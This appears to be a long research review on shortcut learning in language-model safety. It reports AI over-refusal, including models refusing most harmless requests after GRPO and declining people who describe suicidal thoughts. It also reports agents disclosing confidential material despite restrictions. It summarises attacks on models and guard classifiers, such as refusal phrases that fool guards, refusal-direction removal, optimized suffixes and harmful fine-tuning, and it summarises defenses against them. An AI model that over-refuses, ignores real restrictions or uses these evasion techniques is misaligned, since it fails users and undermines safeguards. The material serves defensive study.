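Xiao also tested whether agents respond to the language of a warning or to the risk it describes. In seven document tasks, a legal hold should have stopped the agent, and the hold was stated either as an explicit warning or as plain facts. DeepSeek stopped in every run with the warning and in none with the plain facts. GPT-5.4 stopped in 95 percent of runs with the warning and 48 percent with the facts, and Gemini in 43 and 14 percent, respectively.

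This looks like lexical overfitting, where an agent stops for an empty warning and may also miss a real risk described in neutral language. But the difference could also come from the instruction rather than the alarming words, because the explicit version directly prohibited the action while the factual version left the agent to infer the prohibition. The difference was also inconsistent across seven publishing tasks, where DeepSeek showed none and Gemini stopped slightly more often for the factual version.

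The source check mainly undid the harm from the cautious prompt. With the ordinary prompt, the agents had already completed 80, 67 and 100 percent of the 15 tasks despite the warning. In the publishing tasks, all three agents did better with the check than with the cautious prompt, but only DeepSeek did better with it than with the ordinary prompt.

False trust labels barely changed the results in the document tasks, and in the transcripts, agents compared the warning with the official records. This comparison protects agents only if an attacker can't alter the records. It also doesn't guarantee that agents will respect real restrictions. In the publishing tasks, they disclosed confidential material in 9 of 21 runs with the ordinary prompt and in 6 of 21 with the check.

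### Guard models that trust a refusal

A guard model can check another model's answers, but it can learn a shortcut of its own. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, August 2026) examined WildGuardMix, a widely used training set for guards. All 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in it are labeled "unharmful." A guard that learns to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety makes no mistakes on these examples, but it may also approve an answer that claims to refuse and then gives harmful help. Models sometimes write such answers even when no one is attacking the guard, as the altered Qwen 72B did.

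Feng and colleagues added stock refusal phrases to harmful answers and tested nine guards from six families. They counted an answer as wrongly cleared if the guard had classified it as harmful without a phrase and at least one of three phrases changed the verdict. In seven of the guards, they then looked for attention heads and neurons that contributed to this shortcut and switched them off. The table shows the results for phrases at the start of an answer.

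| Guard | Harmful answers wrongly cleared | After switching off components |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 2.9% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | 0.4% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% | 0.0% |

WildGuard was the worst affected, and its failure rate reached 59 percent in another test. Neutral sentences changed its verdict on only 0.7 percent of harmful answers, so the refusal wording caused the problem. Smaller guards generally did worse than larger ones from the same family, by 6 to 7 points on average.

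The two guards not in the table were trained on Aegis2, a dataset with a wider variety of safe answers. Their rates were 5.6 and 4.9 percent, close to the 5.3 and 3.6 percent for neutral sentences. This suggests that training data causes the shortcut, but the guards also differ in other ways.

A guard can label an answer as complying with a request and still clear it because it contains refusal wording. Five of the guards report both whether an answer is harmful and whether it refuses. When a phrase changed the harm verdict, the refusal label changed as well in only 19 to 66 percent of cases.

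Switching off 0.7 to 8.6 percent of the heads and neurons reduced the average failure rate from 16.4 to 3.4 percent. It also worked on another dataset and for phrases elsewhere in the answer, which the search had not used. The guards still recognized real refusals about as well as before.

Part of the improvement may come from the guards becoming stricter. Llama Guard 3 1B caught 77 percent of unaltered harmful answers after the change, up from 64 percent, but its overall accuracy score fell slightly, so it must also have flagged more harmless answers. The change made the seven guards much harder to fool, and their average overall score barely moved.

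General-purpose models that judge safety can also be swayed by surface cues. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested whether they treat an apology as a sign of safety. Apologetic language could shift the judges' preferences by up to 98 percent, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). Studies that rely on such judges may therefore overrate models that apologize before giving harmful help.

### Refusing someone in distress

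A person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts uses some of the same words as someone asking for dangerous instructions, but usually needs support. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar et al., October 2026) studied how eight models respond to social media posts about suicide and self-harm. Phi-4-mini declined to engage with 21 to 28 percent of the posts, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1 8B declined 10 to 19 percent. Most of the other models rarely refused.

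To test whether the general refusal mechanism was responsible, the researchers computed a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, none of them about suicide. This direction predicted which posts Phi and Llama would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.93. The researchers then removed it while the models answered a selection of posts, including all those the models had refused. Llama's refusals fell from 30–39 percent to under 1 percent. Phi's explicit refusals fell just as far, but it still failed to engage with 10 to 19 percent of the posts, often by deflecting. Removing a random direction had much less effect.

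The general mechanism therefore causes many of these refusals, at least in two small models. This is somewhat surprising because Liu and colleagues found partly separate neurons for suicide prompts in Qwen3-4B. But the models differ, and a shared direction could still feed into separate ways of writing a refusal.

A judge model checked each answer for 29 problems, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. Removing the refusal direction increased the share of answers with at least one problem in five of six comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. On posts from Reddit, the share rose from 45 to 71 percent for Phi and from 48 to 72 percent for Llama. Longer answers give the judge more to criticize, which may explain some of the increase. But the models also mentioned the risk of suicide or self-harm less often, even though longer answers should have made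 that easier.

Telling the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts had a similar effect in some cases. On the full set of Reddit posts, Llama's refusals fell from 13 to 1 percent, but answers with a problem rose from 56 to 72 percent. Instructions written with clinicians, which told models how to acknowledge distress, ask about immediate safety and direct people to human support, worked much better. They significantly reduced problems in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset and lowered refusal in the models that refused most.

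The instructions reduced activity along the refusal direction, so the researchers added that activity back to see how much of the benefit depended on the reduction. On the selected Reddit posts, Phi's refusals rose from 2 to 11 percent, but only 4 percent of its answers had a problem, compared with 45 percent without the instructions. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than suppressing refusal. A language model judged the answers, and the study did not measure whether they helped anyone.

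## Training safety behavior that depends on content

Suppose every harmful request in a training set contains an alarming word and no harmless request does. A model that refuses because of the word gets the same reward as one that refuses based on the likely consequences of answering, and the first behavior is much easier to learn.

Reinforcement learning can lock such a shortcut in. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer's score depends on how far its reward $R_i$ is from the group's average:

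$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely. If the model refuses a harmful request in all eight of its attempts and each refusal earns a reward of 1, every score is zero. The reward then teaches the model nothing more about that request, however crude its reason for refusing.

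*DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) tracked a reasoning model through this kind of training. In the first 40 steps, the model's reward rose quickly and its safety became more dependent on the chat template. Over the next 60 steps, the template mattered less, but the model refused more and more harmless requests, which suggests it had started to rely on alarming words. The reward was then close to its maximum, and the training signal faded. This interpretation rests on a few training curves, and over-refusal can rise for other reasons, but it is what we would expect from the formula.

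In a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, GRPO raised the share of harmful requests that the model resisted from 46 to almost 100 percent. It also raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused from 2 to 74 percent, and the usual safety tests would not have revealed this increase.

### What a paired example teaches

One remedy is to add training examples in which the cue does not predict the right answer. For example, requests for help picking the lock on a neighbor's shed and on one's own shed both contain the alarming phrase "picking the lock," but the model should refuse only the first.

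Let $w$ be 1 if a request contains "pick the lock," and let $c$ be 1 if helping would let someone in without permission. Suppose that a simple model refuses with probability

$$p = \sigma(a\,w + b\,c - 3), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

and learns the weights $a$ and $b$. If the training data contain only the neighbor's shed ($w = c = 1$) and requests unrelated to locks ($w = c = 0$), only the sum $a + b$ matters. A model with $a = 6$ and $b = 0$ refuses to help with the neighbor's shed 95 percent of the time, and so does a model with $a = 0$ and $b = 6$.

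We now add the request about one's own shed, where $w = 1$, $c = 0$ and the model should help. The model that relies on the phrase also refuses this request 95 percent of the time. With $y = 1$ for requests it should refuse and $y = 0$ for the rest, the gradient of the standard loss is $(p - y)\,w$ for $a$ and $(p - y)\,c$ for $b$. For the new request, the gradients are 0.95 and 0, so training on it lowers $a$, the weight on the phrase, and doesn't change $b$, the weight on permission. As $a$ falls, the model refuses the request about the neighbor's shed less often, and training on that request raises both weights. The model can get both requests right only by giving weight to permission.

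Training on the pair teaches the model that the phrase alone doesn't determine whether a request is harmful, but it doesn't fully teach the model to judge requests. The model could instead learn that "my own" makes a request harmless, which anyone could exploit by lying. Preventing the model from learning this shortcut requires more examples, such as a request to use "my own tools" on the neighbor's shed.

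Liu and colleagues generate examples like these automatically. They hide one token of a harmful request at a time and measure how much this changes the probability of a refusal. GPT-4o then writes a harmless request that keeps the most influential words, and DeepSeek-R1 writes a helpful answer to it. Hiding "bomb" also hides the harm, so an influential word isn't necessarily a shortcut, but a harmless request that uses the word is still a useful example.

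For the chat template, the remedy keeps the request the same and changes the cue. It blocks the model's attention to the template and trains the model to still give the same safe answer. The table shows how each remedy affected the 7-billion-parameter model. The drop is the average fall in resistance, in percentage points, when the template is missing.

| Training | Harmful requests resisted | Drop without template | Harmless requests refused | Knowledge and reasoning score |
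|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 46.4% | 1.2 | 1.7% | 67.7 |
| GRPO | 99.9% | 6.5 | 74.3% | 63.9 |
| GRPO with harmless word pairs | 98.4% | 12.9 | 28.7% | 65.1 |
| GRPO with template blocking | 99.3% | 2.6 | 70.0% | 63.0 |
| GRPO with both | 97.1% | 3.6 | 31.0% | 65.8 |

Each remedy reduced the model's reliance on the shortcut it targeted but had little effect on the other. Used alone, the word pairs doubled the model's dependence on the template, presumably because the template was the easiest cue left. Similarly, in role training, a model that no longer relied on the type of task still relied on position.

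After training with the combined method, the model still refuses 31 percent of these harmless requests, compared with 2 percent before safety training. In the version that uses supervised fine-tuning instead of GRPO, the method also lowered resistance to harmful requests from 90 to 86 percent. On three types of jailbreak not used in training, however, it raised average resistance from 93 to 98 percent with GRPO and from 83 to 92 percent with supervised fine-tuning.

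### Recovering from a bad opening

To make shallow alignment deeper, Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Each of these recovery examples has a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on 256 of these, along with ordinary instructions $x'$ and the model's own earlier answers $y'$, to minimize

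$$0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + 0.8\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big].$$

$k$ was zero half of the time and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100. The examples read strangely because the refusal interrupts the harmful answer without any transition.

The training greatly reduced the failure it imitated. When the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer were fixed, the original model continued harmfully 57 percent of the time and the retrained model 4.5 percent. The training helped less against optimized suffixes, whose success rate fell from 37 to 18 percent on the same requests. The model's win rate on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

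Recovery examples did not reliably protect the model from people who fine-tune it on harmful data. For that, Qi and colleagues limited how far fine-tuning could change the early tokens. Their objective multiplies the usual gradient at position $t$ by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the model before fine-tuning and $\beta_t$ sets how strict the limit is. At the start the two models are the same, so $w_t = 1$. Suppose that fine-tuning has raised the probability of "Sure" from 1 to 10 percent. With $\beta_t = 2$, which the researchers used for the second to fifth tokens, the weight is then $2/101$, or about 0.02, and further change almost stops. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, which they used after the fifth token, it is still 0.89.

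After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 88.9 percent of requests without the limit and 4.6 percent with it. The limit also prevented most of the loss of safety from fine-tuning on harmless data. Training on dialogue summaries raised the rate of harmful answers to 23.4 percent without the limit and 3.2 percent with it, and the model's summaries were nearly as good with the limit. The limit reduced performance most in math, where Llama-2's accuracy after fine-tuning was 37.4 percent with it and 41.7 percent without it.

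This method keeps the shortcut. The model still depends on its first few tokens, and fine-tuning can't change them much. This could help a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data, but someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune them with the ordinary objective.

### Refusing without the refusal direction

Many jailbreaks lower activity along the refusal direction. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, tested whether this is why the jailbreaks work. When they reset the activity to its usual level for harmful requests, prompts that had jailbroken three chat models mostly failed.

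Their training method, ReFAT, makes a model practice refusing without the direction. They fine-tuned each model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and for some of these requests they removed the direction from the activations. If $q$ is the probability of removing it, the loss on harmful requests is

$$-\,q\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x,\ \text{direction removed})\big] - (1 - q)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x)\big].$$

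Another loss term trains the model to keep answering harmless requests. The direction shifts as the weights change, so the training procedure recomputes it every four steps. The finished model runs normally, with nothing removed.

Yu and colleagues compared ReFAT with fine-tuning on the same data without removing the direction. When they suppressed the direction in Llama-3 8B, the original model gave harmful answers to 53 percent of requests, the ordinarily fine-tuned one to 51 percent and the ReFAT model to 10 percent. Against the same three models, in that order, optimized suffixes succeeded 27, 28 and 13 percent of the time. More refusal data alone therefore did almost nothing against either attack in this model, and the benefit came from training with the direction removed. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, ReFAT needs only 50 percent more forward passes, while a method that searches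 for new attack suffixes during training needed more than 2,500 times as many.

The training forces the model to use other information, but it doesn't determine whether the model learns to judge requests better or finds another crude cue. Some suffixes still worked on the ReFAT version of Llama-3 by pushing it to answer in Italian or in slang, although a model that judged the consequences of its answer should refuse in any language. Yu and colleagues suggest that the harmless instructions they used to compute the direction were too uniform.

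ReFAT is a special case of latent adversarial training, which searches for a change to a model's activations that makes the model misbehave, then trains the model to behave well despite that change. The usual version searches for a change that makes one particular harmful answer likely. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that this exposes a model to too few kinds of failure. They instead search for many changes at once, without specifying any harmful answer.

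To do this, they add each candidate vector at an early layer and measure the average shift it causes at a later one. The shifts form the columns of a matrix $C$, and the search maximizes its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values:

$$\lVert C \rVert_* \le \sum_k \lVert c_k \rVert,$$

with equality only when the columns are at right angles to each other. Two shifts of length 1 give a norm of about 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are perpendicular. The search therefore favors vectors that have large effects and also differ from one another. Some of the vectors they found made the model role-play, answer in code or switch languages.

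Chen and colleagues retrained three models with each method, and the table shows two of those models. The attack score is an average across seven kinds of jailbreak, on a scale where 100 is the most harmful.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B, attack score | Harmless requests refused | Llama-3 8B, attack score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.4 | 5.6% | 15.7 | 10.0% |
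| One harmful target | 10.2 | 21.5% | 6.6 | 38.4% |
| ReFAT | 8.9 | 16.7% | 7.2 | 29.9% |
| Many different changes | 4.1 | 12.5% | 4.2 | 19.5% |

In the third model, Mistral 7B, the new method also had the lowest attack score, but it led to slightly more refusals of harmless requests than ReFAT did. Every method at least roughly doubled over-refusal in all three models. Yu and colleagues had reported no such increase for ReFAT in Llama-3, which answered 97.2 percent of harmless XSTest questions before the training and 97.6 percent after. Both studies may understate over-refusal because their training data included other prompts from the test they used to measure it. Yu and colleagues trained on 150 XSTest questions, and Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 prompts from a different test, OR-Bench.

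The new method had its clearest advantage on requests disguised as code, where it lowered Llama's score from 22 to 8, while the older methods lowered it only to about 19. Chen and colleagues attribute this advantage to the diversity of the vectors, because training with the 64 most dissimilar ones worked as well as training with all 512. They did not report a test with 64 similar vectors, which would show whether diversity mattered or any 64 vectors would have been enough.

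### Tying refusal to recognized harm

Other researchers keep the refusal direction and try to make it respond more reliably. *HARC* starts from separate measurements of harmfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1 8B. Prompts that gave the model a rule-breaking persona lowered the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. Prompts that another model had reworded did the opposite, and requests disguised as code lowered both.

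This may still be compatible with the finding that jailbreaks all suppress one direction, because Yu and colleagues computed their direction at the last token of the user's turn, where it could partly represent harmfulness. With the persona and reworded prompts, both signals became strong again while the model was writing its harmful answer, which was too late to prevent that answer.

The training method tries to make both signals strong whenever a request is harmful. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the cosine between the activation at the template and the refusal direction. For a harmful request the loss is

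$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}).$$

If the target $m$ is 0.5 and the cosines are 0.6 and 0.1, the loss is 0.4, all of it from the refusal cosine. For harmless requests, any positive cosine adds to the loss. The researchers apply the same terms to the first 32 tokens of the answer, so that harm the model did not detect in the request can still trigger a refusal. No term compares the two signals directly, so the training links them only by raising both on the same requests.

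The table shows the results for Llama-3.1 8B. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| Training | Attacks that succeed, average of four | Requests disguised as code | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Refusal examples | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| DPO | 6.7% | 15.7% | 48.8% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% |

HARC is the only one of these methods that improved both safety and over-refusal. The refusal examples came from the same data, so the comparison is fairly good, but HARC also had a term that kept its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. That term alone could explain some of the difference in over-refusal.

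Requests disguised as code remained a problem because they produce almost no harmfulness signal, and HARC can only strengthen a signal that exists. In Llama-3.1 70B, HARC lowered the success rate of these requests from 69 to 24 percent, while the other three attacks succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. About 160 harmful examples were enough to undo the training. The researchers think this is because the method changes only a small part of the model.

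### Making the source of a text easier to recognize

Models that rank instructions by source can also learn from paired examples, and Wang and colleagues got large improvements by swapping the contents of the system prompt and the user's message. But they worry that fixing one shortcut at a time would never end, so they also tried to make the real difference between the roles easier to detect. If the last token of the system prompt has position number $k$, the first token of the user's message normally has $k + 1$. They changed this to $k + 1 + d$, with $d$ equal to 512 for Llama-3 8B, and fine-tuned the model with the gap in place.

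Without swapped examples, the gap raised resistance to system prompt extraction attacks from 33 to 62 percent. It made little difference against attacks that try to force access, where resistance was 37 percent compared with 33. Swapped examples had raised both figures much further, so fixing the data was more effective in this case. The gap did help with the position shortcut that remained after swapping, and accuracy on ordinary password checks fell by only one or two points. Training the role tags' embeddings had almost no effect.

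A model trained with a larger gap in position numbers still follows a rule about position rather than judging the instructions. But the software that assembles the prompt sets those numbers, so someone who can only write text can't change them. A generic mechanism can be quite safe if attackers don't control its input. Wu and colleagues apply the same idea by adding a vector to every token to mark its role. However, the experiments with the gap covered only one system prompt followed by one message, while real conversations alternate between users, tools and the model many times.

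### Reasoning before the answer

A more direct way to encourage judgment is to train a model to write out its reasoning about a request before it answers. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, for example, teaches models to reason about a written safety policy. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several base models on harmful and harmless requests with step-by-step explanations, then tested the models with 20 kinds of jailbreak.

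| Base model | Attack success, refusals without reasoning | Refusals with reasoning | With weighted preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 26.0% | 7.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 9.2% | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 30.2% | 6.6% | 0.9% |

The last column addresses a mismatch between reasoning and answers. In about 15 percent of the remaining failures, the model reasoned correctly and then answered harmfully, or reasoned badly and answered safely. Hu and colleagues had a judge model score the harm in each part of two candidate answers. If $d_r$ and $d_a$ are the differences in harm between the two candidates' reasoning and between their final answers, the reasoning gets the weight

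$$w_r = \frac{d_r}{d_r + d_a},$$

and the final answer gets the rest. With differences of 1 and 3, a quarter of the training signal goes to the reasoning and three quarters to the answer. Ordinary DPO did almost as well in Llama-3.1, with 1.0 percent, but clearly worse in Llama-2, with 9.1 percent.

Before the training, Hu and colleagues switched off attention heads that seemed important for reasoning in two chat models. The accuracy of probes for correct reasoning fell from just over 60 percent to chance, while the accuracy of probes for harm stayed near 100 percent. They conclude that existing refusals don't rest on reasoning. However, the harm probes were already almost perfect in the earliest layers, where the model has processed little beyond the individual words, so they may have detected vocabulary.

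It is also unclear how much the trained models rely on the reasoning they write. When Hu and colleagues forced a model to skip the reasoning, it stayed about as safe. That is good for security, but it suggests the training also strengthened a refusal mechanism that works without written reasoning. General reasoning skill wasn't enough for safety, since two Phi-4 reasoning models did much worse on the same tests. The researchers measured usefulness with MMLU, whose exam questions rarely sound dangerous, so the results provide little evidence about over-refusal.

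### Looking for safety parameters

If developers knew which weights produce safety behavior, they could protect it more easily during later training by freezing those weights. Researchers have proposed several methods for finding them, but the results are hard to compare because the methods look for different things, including single weights, neurons, whole layers and the small matrices that some fine-tuning methods add. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether each method identifies the same parts of a model when it uses different harmful prompts.

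They ran each method on ten sets of prompts and divided the number of components in all ten resulting regions by the number in at least one:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_{10}|}{|S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_{10}|}.$$

Two regions of 100 weights each that share 80 would score 80/120, or 0.67. Most scores were between 0.28 and 0.72, but one method scored 0.01 on a Mistral model. The researchers could not reproduce the method that looks for layers.

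This is a strict test, since a weight missing from any one of the ten regions doesn't count as shared. Ten random selections of 1 percent of a model's weights would have essentially nothing in common, so a score of 0.3 still indicates a substantial stable core. Most of that core doesn't seem to be specific to safety, though. When Li and colleagues removed the components that also matter for ordinary instructions, the neuron method's score in Llama-2 7B fell from 0.62 to 0.16.

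For the two methods that score single weights, prompts on similar subjects gave more similar regions, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. This fits the evidence that a model handles some kinds of harm separately. One study, for example, found partly different neurons for prompts about suicide. A developer who located safety weights using only prompts about drugs might leave other protections exposed.

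Freezing these regions during fine-tuning has also given conflicting results. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which it preserved safety and one in which it did not stop fine-tuning attacks. Limiting how much fine-tuning changes the first few output tokens avoids this problem, because it doesn't require knowing which parts of the model are responsible for safety.

### Tests that adapt to the defense

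Most of these results come from attacks that existed before the defense, but an attacker who knows about a defense can look for a way around it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defenses against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attention-based defenses showed the same weakness on a small scale, since sharpening helped much less against suffixes optimized for the sharpened models.

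The HARC paper says it did not test attacks designed specifically to defeat its method. Until someone does, its 9 percent figure is best read as a lower bound on a determined attacker's success rate. Yu and colleagues did better in one respect by testing ReFAT with the direction it was meant to make less important suppressed. But they didn't test the other directions that can control refusal, and the retrained model may depend on one of those.

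A good test would also check whether a model has replaced one shortcut with another. Researchers could vary a cue that the training did not address and take harmless prompts from a different source than the training data. Reporting attack success without over-refusal is especially misleading. RepBend, another method in the HARC comparison, lowered attack success in Qwen2.5 7B to 2 percent but also made the model refuse every harmless question in XSTest.

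All of these training experiments used open models with at most 72 billion parameters. The methods require access to a model's weights, so only the developers of the leading closed models could try the methods on them. The results are weak evidence about how the closed models would respond to the same training.

### Replacing the switch or improving what triggers it

If removing one direction can stop a model from refusing, developers could train it to refuse without that direction. ReFAT and latent adversarial training do this, and they have the best results here against people who edit activations. This approach makes most sense for open models, where no one can prevent such edits. But a model that refuses through many mechanisms may be harder to correct when it refuses too much. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, every method of this kind increased over-refusal.

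The argument for keeping the switch is that a shared output stage does little harm if the detectors that feed it are good. An attacker who can only write prompts still has to fool the detectors or block their signals. Paired examples improve the detectors, and HARC strengthens their connection to refusal. HARC also reduced over-refusal, which is some evidence for this approach. But 160 training examples can undo it, so it offers little protection once the weights are public.

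For a model that a company hosts, improving the triggers seems the better choice, with a separate classifier as a second layer. The classifier can be a guard model or can read the model's own activations, as Latent Guard does. If an attack gets past the model 10 percent of the time and past the classifier 10 percent of the time, it gets past both 1 percent of the time, provided that their errors are independent. If the same disguise gets past both, the figure could be as high as 10 percent. A classifier trained on similar data to the model is likely to share some of its shortcuts. Guard models also have their own, such as rating an answer as safe because it contains a stock refusal.

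False alarms also add up across layers. In Jordan's test of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's classifier blocked almost three times as many harmless prompts as the model refused. A second layer can therefore make a system safer but worse at handling harmless requests, unless developers train the classifier on paired examples too.
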